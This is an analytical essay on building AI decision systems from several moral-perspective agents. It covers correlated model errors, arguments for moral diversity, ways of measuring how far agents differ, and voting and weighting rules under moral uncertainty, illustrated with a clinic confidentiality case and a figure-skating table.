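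*Odds Law* (2026) gives a formula for estimating how much is lost when agents' votes are correlated. If the votes of n agents have correlation γ, the share voting each way varies as much as it would among n / (1 + (n − 1)γ) independent voters. By this measure, five agents with a correlation of 0.5 count as about 1.7 independent ones, and adding more agents with the same correlation will never bring the total above 2.

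Language models tend to make strongly correlated errors. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) compares the trading calls of Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek on the same stocks. If their errors had been independent, a majority vote would have been right 64.9% of the time. It was right 59.9% of the time, about the same as a single model, because the correlation was 0.96. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time, on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. Still, at least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) fits a statistical model to the votes of 28 language models, which implies that even a very large committee would keep making some errors.

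Those are factual questions, and the models were not meant to differ in outlook. Agents with different moral perspectives might share fewer errors, even with a common base model, but designers would have to measure whether they do.

Takeshita and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on combining moral agents. They fine-tuned a language model separately on examples of utilitarianism, deontology and virtue ethics, then combined the three models' scores with equal credences. They tested the result on short everyday scenarios labeled according to commonsense morality. The individual models agreed with 76.5%, 71.5% and 77.1% of the labels, and the combination agreed with 82.3%. If three judges with those accuracies made independent errors, their majority vote would be right 84.5% of the time. The comparison is rough because the combination used scores instead of votes, but it suggests that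 many of the models' errors cancelled out.

It is less clear that moral diversity was responsible. Takeshita and colleagues did not compare their ensemble with three models trained on the same theory, and combining classifiers often helps regardless of their training data. The utilitarian examples were also rated by the well-being of one person in each scenario, not of everyone affected. A bigger problem is that Takeshita and colleagues used commonsense morality to mark the answers, although they wanted to build on ethical theories because commonsense morality may be wrong. Their result is good evidence that an ensemble can predict ordinary moral opinion, but very little evidence that it is closer to the moral truth.

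### Solving harder problems

Diversity might also help a group find answers that none of its members would have found alone:

1. Any one way of thinking gets stuck on some problems.
2. Different ways of thinking get stuck in different places.
3. Moral decisions are problems of this kind.

Therefore, a system with several moral perspectives will find better solutions.

Lu Hong and Scott Page formalized a version of this idea in 2004. In their theorem, problem solvers all score solutions the same way but search for them differently. Each solver improves a solution until stuck, then passes it to the next. The group stops when nobody can improve it further. No solver always finds the best solution, but for every worse solution, the population contains someone who can improve it. Hong and Page proved that, under these and some technical assumptions, a group chosen at random from a large enough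 population can beat a group of the best individual performers.

Abigail Thompson, a mathematician, objected in 2014 that the theorem has little content beyond its assumptions. When the population is large enough, the group of top performers consists of copies of the single best solver, all stuck in the same places. The theorem also assumes that whenever some solvers are stuck, another can continue, and the random group contains enough different solvers to guarantee success. The result is therefore weak evidence about real teams, whose best members are rarely identical.

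Moral agents also violate the assumption that everyone scores solutions in the same way. In the clinic example, the outcome agent would change keeping the confidence to telling the partner, which it considers an improvement. The duty agent would then change it back, and the two could continue forever. Hong and Page's argument applies better to thinking of options than to choosing between them. An agent focused on care might suggest pressing the patient to tell the partner, and the others might accept this as a tolerable second best. This benefit is real but smaller than we would expect from the argument, and a designer might get it by asking one model for more options.

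Santos-Lang's *Our Responsibility to Manage Evaluative Diversity* (2014) applies the idea to machines more directly. By "evaluative diversity" he means differences in how members of a team evaluate things when they make decisions, and he distinguishes four types of machine:

- *Gadfly* machines generate unpredictable alternatives, for example by using random numbers.
- *Relational* machines give priority to whatever is closest to them in a network.
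- *Institutional* machines follow fixed, objective rules.
- *Negotiator* machines learn by switching to whichever strategy has worked best so far.

He describes a trading program that combines three of them. A gadfly component randomly alters the trading rules, an institutional component applies the old and new rules to simulated trades, and a negotiator keeps whichever set earns more. These different components clearly do better together. However, the program settles every disagreement between them by a single value, profit, whereas moral agents in an ensemble may hold different values even when they all use the same method.

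His evidence for the benefits of evaluative diversity is thin. He wrote a self-quiz and found many people of each type among internet users in the United States, but this shows only that people answer his quiz differently. He also reads eight religious and philosophical texts, including the Quran and the Analects, as sharing six teachings that keep the types in balance, but he chose the texts and interpreted them through his own categories. He adds that every society surviving into the modern era has been evaluatively diverse, but this is no evidence of what diversity contributes if the societies that collapsed were diverse too.

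Gudmunsen (2023), in *Artificial Moral Agency*, wants artificial moral agents because they could offer moral views from outside humanity. People correct their individual biases by comparing views with one another, but this can't remove a bias that all humans share. Asking more humans, he writes, is "like trying to dry yourself with a wet towel". Extraterrestrials would be the ideal source of outside views, and artificial agents with values of their own might be the next best.

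If Gudmunsen is right, current ensembles mostly repeat the human viewpoint, because their agents learn from human labels and represent human theories. He thinks that conventionally designed agents generally lack the necessary autonomy, and that the most promising route is to let artificial agents evolve. His argument gives a reason to create an independent artificial viewpoint and compare it with ours, but not to average it with others inside a decision system.

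Santos-Lang's analogy with blood types has a similar limitation. A population with several blood types can survive more diseases because different people have different types, and nobody benefits from having a blend. If the danger is that one way of evaluating will fail everywhere at once, a society might be safer with ten different systems than with ten copies of one balanced ensemble.

### Legitimacy

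The arguments so far are about making better decisions. Another concerns what a system owes to the people it affects:

1. A system that makes decisions for people who disagree about morality exercises power over them.
2. Such power is legitimate only if those people can find their own moral view represented in it.
3. An agent that holds their view represents it.

Therefore, the system should contain an agent for each view among the people affected.

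In Robinson's terms, this is an argument for compromise. It doesn't depend on the views being true, and it can justify including one that makes the system less accurate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar defence of democracy, that excluding people from decisions is unfair even if they are clearly incompetent. The philosopher David Estlund more moderately accepts that some citizens judge better than others, but argues that nobody can identify the better judges beyond reasonable doubt, so those excluded could rightly object to being ruled by the rest. Someone whose moral view a designer has left out as mistaken could make the same objection.

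The second premise is too strong, because some people's moral views include persecuting their neighbours. *Normative Moral Pluralism for AI* proposes a threshold for reasonable views that would exclude discrimination against a religious minority. But the threshold would also exclude refusing to sacrifice one person to save a million, a position that the paper acknowledges deontology can support. Strict deontologists affected by the system would have good reason to ask who set the threshold and whether they had any say in it.

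The claim that an agent represents people's views is weaker still. A member of parliament represents voters partly because they chose her and can remove her. Nobody elects a sanctity agent, and a religious person might not recognise her own convictions in one that learned mainly from annotators who don't share them. An agent could also have so little weight that it never changes a decision.

People can also have a say in a system without having an agent in it. The residents of a town could debate and vote to install a purely utilitarian system, and that might be more legitimate than an ensemble whose five values a company chose for them. I therefore read this argument as a case for giving people influence over the system, and an ensemble is one possible way to do that.

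### Diversity as a good in itself, and as a division of labor

Some philosophers value moral diversity more directly:

1. A world with varied moral outlooks is better than a uniform one, either in itself or because different people can then do different kinds of good.
2. Putting several outlooks into a decision system adds to this variety, or reproduces its benefits.

Therefore, there is some reason to build the system that way.

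Schwitzgebel (2026), in *The Intrinsic Value of Diversity*, defends the view that variety is good in itself. He asks readers to imagine a planet on the far side of the galaxy that will never affect anyone here. He expects that most people would hope it has life, that the life is varied, and that some of its inhabitants can make art and tell jokes. He thinks they would also hope that the inhabitants disagree about ethics, within limits. He admits that he has only described this vividly, not argued for it. But he gives two reasons not to make ethics an exception, namely that many dilemmas have no single best answer and that people's moral values are bound up with their different ways of life.

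Even a reader who shares his hopes for the planet has little reason to build an ensemble. The planet is better because its inhabitants live and think differently, and adding a component that scores options for sanctity doesn't add another way of living. If millions of people took advice from the same ensemble, its blended answers might make their outlooks more alike.

A more practical argument is based on the division of labor. Nguyen and Bailey (2025), in *Outline of "Moral Diversity and the Division of Moral Labor"*, suggest that some good moral temperaments are hard for one person to combine. A person who is quick to anger at injustice tends to overlook reasons for sympathy, and a very forgiving person tends to overlook reasons for anger. If both temperaments are valuable, a community may need different people to have them. This involves more than dividing up tasks, because the specialists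 may disagree about the goal. For example, when a student plagiarises, one teacher wants punishment and another wants to give a second chance, and it may be good to have both teachers. The outline is for a paper in progress, and Nguyen and Bailey say explicitly that they offer no conclusive argument.

Part of this argument also applies to a single decision system. Nguyen and Bailey think it can help to have several viewpoints represented at once at a critical moment, much as opposing lawyers bring out more of a case than one neutral investigator. Separate agents might help in the same way if a specialist would catch something that a single model told to consider everything would overlook, but that has to be tested empirically.

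Other parts of Nguyen and Bailey's argument count against blending agents' answers. Nguyen had one academic advisor who adjusted comments to his mood and another who was always blunt, and he valued knowing which one to go to. If their comments had been averaged, he would have had neither kind of advice. Nguyen and Bailey oppose the view that each individual should have the right balance of all the virtues, and an ensemble that blends its agents' answers looks from the outside like such an individual. People who want to choose between dependable specialists would be better served by separate systems.

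### If there are no moral facts

The error-cancellation argument is the most exposed to anti-realism, because agents can only be accurate if there are correct answers. But the mathematics only requires a standard of correctness that exists before the agents vote. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that norms a society has already constructed could provide one, and Dietrich and Spiekermann discuss using the preference of the majority. An anti-realist could therefore ask the agents what the residents of a town would approve of, and measure their errors by surveying the residents. This would also change which agents belong in the ensemble, because the best predictors of local opinion may have nothing to do with utilitarianism or Kantian ethics.

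If no moral theory is correct, the argument from uncertainty also has to concern a different kind of uncertainty, because a credence can't be the probability that a theory is correct. An anti-realist may still be unsure which values she would endorse after more thought, or whether anti-realism is true, and either doubt gives her some reason to hedge. The problem-solving argument doesn't depend on moral facts. It requires agents to agree on what counts as an improvement, and the truth of moral realism would not help them agree.

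The argument from legitimacy holds up best without moral realism, because people who think morality is a human invention can still refuse to live under someone else's version of it. Realists may find the argument harder to accept, since it may require them to give influence to a view they believe is false. They also have difficulty valuing diversity for its own sake. A reader of Schwitzgebel's essay asked whether anyone can sincerely want some people to pull the lever in a trolley problem and others not to, when one of those choices may be seriously wrong. An anti-realist can answer yes more comfortably. Both sides can accept the argument from division of labor, provided they value what the different specialists achieve.

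These differences affect which agents a designer should include. A designer who wants accuracy should drop an agent that is usually wrong, and gains little from one that repeats another's mistakes. But both kinds of agent may have to stay if the goal is legitimacy and each represents people who are subject to the decisions.

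## Measuring how far moral agents differ

A designer who wants to leave out redundant agents needs a way to measure how far agents differ. Wu and colleagues compare their five value-specific agents using a measure called cognitive diversity. Other researchers compare rankings, verdicts or survey answers. The choice of measure matters because two agents can be identical on one and complete opposites on another.

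### Rank-score curves

Any agent that scores a list of options has three functions:

- The *score function* s takes an option and returns the agent's score for it.
- The *rank function* r takes an option and returns its place in the agent's order, where 1 is the highest score.
- The *rank-score function* f takes a place and returns the score of whichever option is there: f(i) = s(r⁻¹(i)).

In the clinic example, the duty agent scores its first choice 10, its second 6 and its last 0, so its rank-score function is 10, 6, 0. Rescaling each agent's scores so that the highest is 1 and the lowest is 0 makes agents with different scales comparable. The duty agent's rank-score function then becomes 1, 0.6, 0.

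The cognitive diversity of two agents A and B is the root-mean-square distance between their curves over n options:

CD(A, B) = √( Σ (f_A(i) − f_B(i))² / n )

The cognitive diversity between two agents is the square root of the average squared difference between their curves at each place. In their March 2026 paper, Wu and colleagues divide the sum of squared differences by n − 1 instead of n, the number of options, which makes every distance about 7% larger when there are eight options. An agent's *diversity strength* is the average cognitive diversity between it and each of the other agents.

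If an agent's curve drops steeply after first place, the agent considers one option far better than the rest. If it stays high until the end, the agent finds nearly everything acceptable and one option terrible. A strict moralist and an easygoing one could have differently shaped curves even if they rank the options identically.

### Three judges and eight skaters

Wu and colleagues illustrate these ideas with a figure skating competition. The table gives each judge's marks, with ranks in brackets.

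| Skater | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Sum of marks | Sum of ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.6 (5) | 9.7 (3) | 9.8 (3) | 29.1 (2nd) | 11 (3rd) |
| 2 | 9.8 (3) | 9.2 (8) | 9.9 (2) | 28.9 (3rd) | 13 (4th) |
| 3 | 9.7 (4) | 9.9 (2) | 10 (1) | 29.6 (1st) | 7 (1st) |
| 4 | 9.5 (6) | 9.3 (7) | 9.7 (4) | 28.5 (6th) | 17 (7th) |
| 5 | 9.9 (2) | 9.4 (6) | 9.5 (6) | 28.8 (4th) | 14 (5th) |
| 6 | 9.4 (7) | 9.6 (4) | 9.6 (5) | 28.6 (5th) | 16 (6th) |
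| 7 | 9.3 (8) | 9.5 (5) | 9.4 (7) | 28.2 (7th) | 20 (8th) |
| 8 | 10 (1) | 10 (1) | 7 (8) | 27.0 (8th) | 10 (2nd) |

Skater 8 comes last when the marks are added and second when the ranks are added. Two judges gave this skater a perfect 10, but judge 3 gave a 7, more than two points below any other mark in the competition. Adding ranks limits the effect of that mark because last place counts as 8 however low the mark is. If judge 3 had given a 9.3, the skater would still have been last on that judge's list, but would have come second by either method.

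Wu and colleagues describe judge 3 as manipulating the result, and in that case adding ranks is clearly better. But if skater 8 fell and only judge 3 saw it, the 7 contains real information, most of which is lost when ranks are added. Moral agents present the same trade-off. If the three clinic agents count equally, adding raw scores favours telling the partner, with 100 points against 76 for pressing the patient and 14 for keeping the confidence. Adding ranks favours pressing the patient, because the outcome agent's larger numbers no longer matter, but it also leaves the duty agent no way to forbid an option.

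The judges' rescaled curves are as follows.

| Curve | 1st place | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th | 7th | 8th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.00 |
| Judge 2 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.00 |
| Judge 3 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.00 |

From these figures, the cognitive diversity of judges 1 and 2 is about 0.06. Judge 3 is about 0.37 from judge 1 and 0.41 from judge 2. The diversity strengths are therefore about 0.21, 0.23 and 0.39. (Judge 2's second-place value should be 0.875 according to the raw marks, not 0.75. Correcting it changes 0.06 to 0.05 and 0.41 to 0.40.)

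Judges 1 and 2 look almost interchangeable on this measure, but they barely agree about the skating. Judge 1 has skater 2 in third place, and judge 2 has the same skater last. Spearman's rank correlation is a standard way to measure such agreement. It is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for opposite ones and around 0 for unrelated ones. If d is the difference between an option's two ranks, the formula without ties is

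ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (n(n² − 1))

For judges 1 and 2, the squared differences add up to 68, so ρ = 1 − 408/504 = 0.19. This small agreement depends on skater 8, whom both judges ranked first. Among the other seven skaters, ρ = −0.21.

Removing skater 8 also shows that judge 3 seemed the most different because of a single mark. The remaining marks of judges 1 and 3 both fall in equal steps of 0.1, so their rescaled curves are identical and their cognitive diversity drops from 0.37 to exactly 0. Judge 3's ranking of the remaining seven skaters also correlates better with each of the other two judges' rankings (0.43 and 0.21) than those two rankings correlate with each other.

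Wu and colleagues suggest using the curves to detect bias, but the curves would reveal only crude manipulation. If judge 3 had given skater 8 a 9.3, judge 3 would still have ranked a rival's favourite last, with a curve identical to judge 1's.

### Opposite rankings, zero diversity

Cognitive diversity compares the shape of two agents' scoring, regardless of which options they prefer. Two agents can therefore rank the options in exactly opposite orders and still have a cognitive diversity of zero.

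This happens in the clinic example, where the outcome agent's scores of 100, 60 and 0 give the same curve as the duty agent's scores of 0, 6 and 10. The care agent's curve is 1, 0.4, 0.

| Pair | Cognitive diversity | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome and duty | 0 | −1 |
| Outcome and care | 0.12 | −0.5 |
| Duty and care | 0.12 | 0.5 |

The two agents with the sharpest moral conflict count as duplicates under this measure. The care agent prefers the compromise that both of the others rank second, yet it has twice the diversity strength of either. This has practical consequences because Wu and colleagues weight agents by diversity strength when combining them.

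The measure makes more sense in fields such as drug discovery, where it has mostly been useful. All the scoring systems there have the same target, and the question is how to combine them. *Diversity-Aware Ensemble of Quantum-Classical Models via Combinatorial Fusion* (2026) fairly describes it as an alternative to measures of correlation and of disagreement between predictions, but the moral disagreement that motivates an ensemble is about options.

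One of Wu and colleagues' experiments shows that the curves can reflect technical differences instead of moral ones. They trained five classifiers to predict whether people would call an action clearly wrong. Two were language models, and three were older kinds of program that use word frequencies. All five learned from the same moral labels, so none had its own normative perspective. The curves of the two language models formed one cluster, and those of the three older programs formed another. Wu and colleagues reasonably read this as strong diversity between the two groups, which came from differences in how the programs process text.

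They also suggest adding an agent for a further value, such as liberty or honesty, only if it contributes a meaningfully different perspective. That test is sensible, but cognitive diversity is the wrong measure for it. A new agent that copied the loyalty agent's preferences but used a steeper curve would pass, while one with the opposite preferences and the same curve would fail.

### Measures of disagreement

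Rank correlation is the simplest replacement when every agent scores the same options. But it counts a swap between first and second place the same as a swap between seventh and eighth, even though usually only the top place affects the decision.

If agents return verdicts such as "permissible" or "wrong", a designer can count how often the verdicts differ. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) does this for a single model that judges the same cases in different languages. The result depends heavily on the cases, since agents with very different views may agree about nearly all everyday matters. Some agreement also occurs by chance. Two agents that each call 90% of actions permissible would agree 82% of the time if their verdicts were unrelated. Cohen's kappa corrects for such chance agreement by subtracting the amount expected. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025)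 proposes a measure that also accounts for the probability each model gives its answers, because two models may choose the same answer with very different confidence.

Moral agents can reach the same verdict for different reasons, so comparing verdicts alone can miss how they differ. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) gave 500 moral questions to people and to several language models. Three leading models agreed with the majority human answer 88% to 89% of the time. For actions they judged wrong, people and models also chose from ten moral principles, such as harm, honesty and keeping promises. The researchers measured overlap by dividing the number of principles that two respondents both chose by the number that either chose. Overlap between people and models averaged 0.35. Among people it was only 0.42, so people and models differ less than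 the 0.35 alone suggests. Among the leading models it was much higher, at 0.69. A model's stated reasons may not be what produced its verdict, but for an ensemble meant to represent different reasons, comparing stated reasons is still more relevant than comparing verdicts alone.

### Nineteen cultures and a value survey

Researchers can use a survey to compare agents that don't share a list of options. *Beyond Alignment* (2026) does this with the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about subjects such as religion, trust and migration. The study covers 19 cultures and 18 base models. A short prompt tells each agent which country it comes from and asks it to answer according to that culture's typical values.

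The distance between two agents is the square root of the summed squared differences between their answers, divided by the largest value that root could have. Suppose they answer 1 and 3 on a question with four options, and 5 and 8 on a question with ten. The differences are 2 and 3, and the largest possible differences are 3 and 9. The distance is √(4 + 9) / √(9 + 81) = 0.38, or 38 on a scale of 100. A system's diversity is the average distance over all pairs of agents. Questions with more options count for more, which seems hard to justify morally.

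The most common answers of the real populations give a diversity of 44.07, while the best system in the main comparison scored 36.12. Mixing base models within a system narrowed the gap but did not close it. Choosing the cultures carefully also helped only a little. The researchers tried all 11,628 possible groups of five cultures for three of the strongest models, and the most diverse groups scored between 29.2 and 35.5. The true gap is probably larger, because some of the systems' measured diversity is noise. Five agents with the same Chinese identity and base model still scored between 4.57 and 15.21.

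The study also measured alignment, meaning how closely each agent's answers match those of its assigned culture. Across systems, diversity and alignment were almost unrelated (r = −0.12). The two must become related as alignment approaches perfection, because perfectly aligned agents would be as diverse as the populations they represent. But at the levels current systems reach, a good average alignment score is weak evidence that the group preserves the differences between cultures, because each agent might be fairly close to its target and still err in the same direction as the others.

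A high diversity score is not enough either, because agents that answered many ten-option questions at random would score about 45, slightly above the real populations. A designer therefore has to check both measures.

In a case study, the researchers tested whether survey diversity affects decisions. They took the least and most diverse groups of five cultures for one model, Claude Opus 4.7, and gave them 13 public projects to choose from, such as surveillance cameras, green energy and language support for immigrants. Each agent chose four projects, 20 times, giving 400 votes per group. The more diverse group spread its votes more widely than the less diverse group, which voted mostly for a few projects. Two other models showed the same pattern.

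This is useful evidence that the survey distance reflects differences that matter for choices, which a measure of cognitive diversity cannot guarantee. But the two groups also contained different cultures, and the researchers accept that they have not isolated the effect of diversity. A wider spread of votes is not necessarily better either, since a town with four urgent needs might do well to concentrate on them. The agents in this case study voted separately, and diversity fell in every system tested when agents saw one another's answers before responding.

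### How similar are the underlying models?

The evidence suggests that using several companies' models does not by itself produce very different moral perspectives.

In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) took 3,000 real requests for advice from Reddit and wrote possible responses, each expressing one of ten values such as security, tradition or benevolence. Ten models from American and Chinese companies chose between the responses, and each model's profile was how often it chose each value. The profiles of every pair of models correlated at 0.99 or higher, while correlations between pairs of people in a group of 47 from the United States ranged from −0.79 to 0.98. Part of this contrast is due to noise in the human profiles, since each person answered only about 110 questions and the models answered thousands. Noise is unlikely to explain why some people had nearly opposite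 priorities and no two models did. However, two models with the same profile can still choose differently in many individual cases.

Models also seem to underestimate how much people disagree. *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?* (2025) compared models' moral ratings for different countries with the results of two international surveys. The models' ratings varied less from country to country than the survey answers did.

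The best-known evidence of similarity between models comes from open-ended writing. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave models 100 requests with many good answers, such as writing a metaphor about time. They converted each response into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then compared the lists. Responses from different models were 71% to 82% similar on average. They warn that an ensemble of models that share much of their training may not be truly diverse.

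Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that these percentages lack a fair comparison. Two responses to the same request share a topic, a language and a rough length, so they will look similar even if their ideas differ. Schaeffer and colleagues found a typical similarity of about 70% even between responses with clearly different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Some convergence remained, because responses in the original study exceeded 80% similarity two to three times as often as these pairs did. But there was no comparison with human responses, and people may describe time as a river just as often. The objection considerably weakens the headline figure. This method is also likely to show high similarity between moral agents' free-text answers even when they recommend opposite actions.

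Evidence about shared errors is stronger because it comes from questions with known answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong options at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. The errors in a panel of more accurate models may therefore be less independent.

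Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, so by the formula for correlated votes given earlier, the nine models count as about 2.2 independent ones. For panels of people answering three such sets of questions, Kohli estimates 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes. In each of the three most similar pairs of models, the two models came from different companies. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike. For numerical estimates, *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found a correlation of 0.59 between different models' errors, which makes 30 estimates worth fewer than two independent ones.

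These tests of shared errors did not give the models different moral views to apply. Huang and colleagues came closer by asking four models to pick the response that best fitted a named value. The models were right 88.7% of the time on average. Asking them to act as a person who holds that value lowered accuracy, by up to 6.6 percentage points for one model. So models that give similar answers by default can still give quite different ones when told to, at least when someone has already written a response for each value. The survey study suggests that the differences shrink when an agent has to work out for itself what a perspective implies.

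The all-Chinese system in that study also suggests a control for any moral ensemble. A designer could give all five agents the same value, count how often their verdicts differ, then repeat the count with five different values. If the second count is hardly higher, the assigned values contribute very little to the disagreement, however far apart the agents' rank-score curves are.

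## Weighing and voting among ethical theories

After measuring how far the three clinic agents differ, the assistant still needs a rule for choosing what to do. Philosophers who study moral uncertainty have proposed such rules, and programmers have borrowed several of them. The rules treat each agent as a theory that might be correct and its weight as a credence. In the clinic, the agents score three options: telling the partner (T), pressing the patient (P) and keeping the confidence (K). The outcome agent (credence 0.40) gives them 100, 60 and 0, the duty agent (0.35) gives them 0, 6 and 10, and the care agent (0.25) gives them 0, 10 and 4. The table shows the results of applying seven rules to these numbers.

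| Rule | T | P | K | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most credible theory | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.35 | T |
| Expected choiceworthiness, raw scores | 40 | 28.6 | 4.5 | T |
| Expected choiceworthiness, each agent scaled to 0–1 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.45 | P |
| Expected choiceworthiness, equal variance | −0.28 | 0.45 | −0.16 | P |
| Borda count | 0.80 | 1.25 | 0.95 | P |
| Proportional chances | 40% | 25% | 35% | by lot |
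| Nash bargaining | 0 | 0.68 | 0 | P |

Four of the seven rules select P, but their results are not independent. No agent ranks P last, and on each agent's own scale it lies at least 60% of the way from the worst option to the best. Rules that ignore differences in scale tend to favor options like P.

### Following one theory

The simplest rule, which philosophers call My Favourite Theory, is to act on the theory with the highest credence. It picks T, because the outcome agent has the most credence and ranks T first. Its main attraction is that it doesn't require comparing one theory's scores with another's.

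The rule's choice depends on how we count theories. Suppose the outcome agent turns out to cover two versions of utilitarianism, one that counts only the partner's health and one that also counts the patient's distress. Each has a credence of 0.20, and both rank T first. The duty agent is now the favourite, so the rule switches to K, although T has as much support as before. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) think this problem is enough to reject the view.

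Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman, who defended the rule in 2014, proposed counting two theories as one only if the decision-maker is certain they will never prescribe different things. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord reply with the example of Tracy, who is almost sure that benefits to worse-off people count for more but doesn't know how much more. She has 1% confidence in each of 98 precise versions of this view and 2% in plain utilitarianism. Under the rule, she must follow utilitarianism, even in a case where its choice is wrong according to all 98 other theories.

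A natural repair is to choose the option most likely to be permissible, however many theories permit it. If each clinic agent permits only its first choice, the rule still selects T, but splitting the outcome agent no longer affects the result. But the repaired rule ignores how much is at stake. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, imagine Kira choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She has 40% credence that only human welfare matters, 30% that the welfare of vertebrates does too, 10% that clams count as well, and 20% in a rule against ever eating pork. Her favourite theory recommends the pork pie, which she is 60% sure is wrong. The repaired rule recommends the linguine, which is permissible on theories with 50% of her credence. Newberry and Ord think the curry is plausibly the best choice, because it would be only slightly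 less enjoyable and is not seriously wrong on any of the theories.

### Adding up the scores

To take stakes into account, a system can maximize expected choiceworthiness. For each option a, it multiplies each theory's score W by that theory's credence C and adds up the results:

EC(a) = Σ Cᵢ × Wᵢ(a)

The usual argument for this rule is an analogy with risk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* describes a doctor, Jill, with three drugs for a minor skin complaint. Drug A will relieve it. Of drugs B and C, one will cure it completely and the other will kill the patient, and she can't tell which is which. If relief is worth 90, a cure 100 and death −100, drug A has an expected value of 90, while B and C each have 0. Jill should prescribe A even though she is certain it isn't the best drug. Defenders of expected choiceworthiness say that moral uncertainty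 works the same way, so the right choice may be one that no theory ranks first.

Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, question the analogy with gambling because a gambler can measure every outcome in dollars, while absolutist deontology and utilitarianism have no such common unit. They also find it more attractive to look for a good compromise between theories than for the best gamble.

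The clinic shows why the missing unit matters. On raw scores, T gets 0.40 × 100 = 40, all from the outcome agent. P gets 24 + 2.1 + 2.5 = 28.6 and K gets 4.5. T wins, but only because the outcome agent uses a scale of 0 to 100. If a designer changes the units by dividing that agent's scores by ten, T drops from first place to last with 4, behind P with 7 and K with 4.5.

### Putting the theories on one scale

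Normalization rescales each theory's scores so that they can be compared across theories. The simplest method is the 0–1 scaling already used for rank-score curves. The outcome agent's scores become 1, 0.6 and 0, the duty agent's 0, 0.6 and 1, and the care agent's 0, 1 and 0.4. P then wins with 0.24 + 0.21 + 0.25 = 0.70.

Variance normalization uses the scores of all the options, not just the highest and lowest. It subtracts a theory's average score from each of its scores, then divides by the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the scores are. According to Newberry and Ord, work by Cotton-Barratt and colleagues found this the most promising form of normalization. In the clinic, it ranks the options in the same order as the 0–1 method because all three agents' scores have the same standard deviation once they are on a 0–1 scale.

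Both methods try to give theories equal influence, whatever units each theory uses. This is reasonable if the units are arbitrary, but it also removes real differences in stakes.

Normalized scores also depend on which options are on the list. Suppose the clinic case gains a fourth option, posting the patient's diagnosis online. The outcome agent scores it −900 and the care agent −90. The duty agent gives it 0, the same as T, because both break the promise. No agent prefers the new option to T, so adding it should be irrelevant. But under the 0–1 method, the outcome agent's scores for T, P and K become 1, 0.96 and 0.90, and the care agent's become 0.90, 1 and 0.94. Those two agents now seem nearly indifferent between the three serious options, while the duty agent's scores haven't changed. K now wins with 0.945 against 0.844 for P. Variance normalization also switches to K.

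One remedy is to remove any option if another is at least as good according to every theory and better according to at least one, then normalize over the rest. This works here, but it would not help if some theory slightly favored the terrible option.

### Counting ranks

Some theories may only rank options, with no fact about how much better one is than another. The Borda count needs only the rankings. With three options, a theory's first choice gets two points, its second choice gets one, and its last gets none. The system multiplies these points by the theory's credence and adds the results across theories. P gets 0.40 + 0.35 + 0.50 = 1.25, K gets 0.95 and T gets 0.80.

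This discards information when a theory does have meaningful scores. The care agent's drop from P to K counts the same as its drop from K to T, although the first is 6 points and the second is 4. The count would be the same even if the care agent scored T as a catastrophe.

Adding a near-copy of an option can also change the winner of a Borda count. Suppose the assistant could keep the confidence and also write an unnecessarily long note about it in the patient's file, which every agent ranks just below K. With four options, the points run from three down to zero, and K now beats P by 1.95 to 1.90. The duty agent ranks both K and its near-copy above P, so the extra option widens the gap between K and P on its list. A language model that generates its own options could easily produce such copies.

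### Lotteries and the moral parliament

The proportional chances rule picks an option at random, with each option's chance equal to the total credence of the theories that vote for it. T therefore has a 40% chance, K 35% and P 25%. Even an option backed only by a theory with little credence sometimes wins, so a majority can't win every time. But the assistant might treat two patients in identical situations differently, and most people would want a better reason for that than random choice.

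Newberry and Ord use the lottery mainly to put pressure on negotiations between delegates. In their moral parliament, an idea Nick Bostrom first suggested in 2006, each theory has delegates in proportion to its credence. The clinic's parliament would have 40 outcome delegates, 35 duty delegates and 25 care delegates. They negotiate believing that a lottery will decide, and they may trade votes or propose new options. They then vote, and the option with the most votes wins. Because the delegates are imaginary, they can keep believing in the lottery, whereas real politicians would eventually notice the deception.

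Without negotiation, T would win by 40 votes to 35 and 25, but the threat of a lottery leads the delegates to choose P. The lottery would give the outcome agent an expected score of 0.40 × 100 + 0.25 × 60 = 55. The duty agent could expect 5 and the care agent 3.9. Agreeing on P gives all three a higher score, with 60 for the outcome agent, 6 for the duty agent and 10 for the care agent. Each delegate can see this without comparing its points with another agent's.

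Newberry and Ord argue that expected choiceworthiness tends to pick extreme options, while a parliament is good at finding compromises. Their preferred version may find fewer compromises than this suggests. Suppose two theories with equal credence each score their own favourite option 1 and the other's favourite 0. The lottery gives each theory an expected score of 0.5. If a compromise would score only 0.45 on each theory, delegates who want the highest expected score will reject it, and so will expected choiceworthiness.

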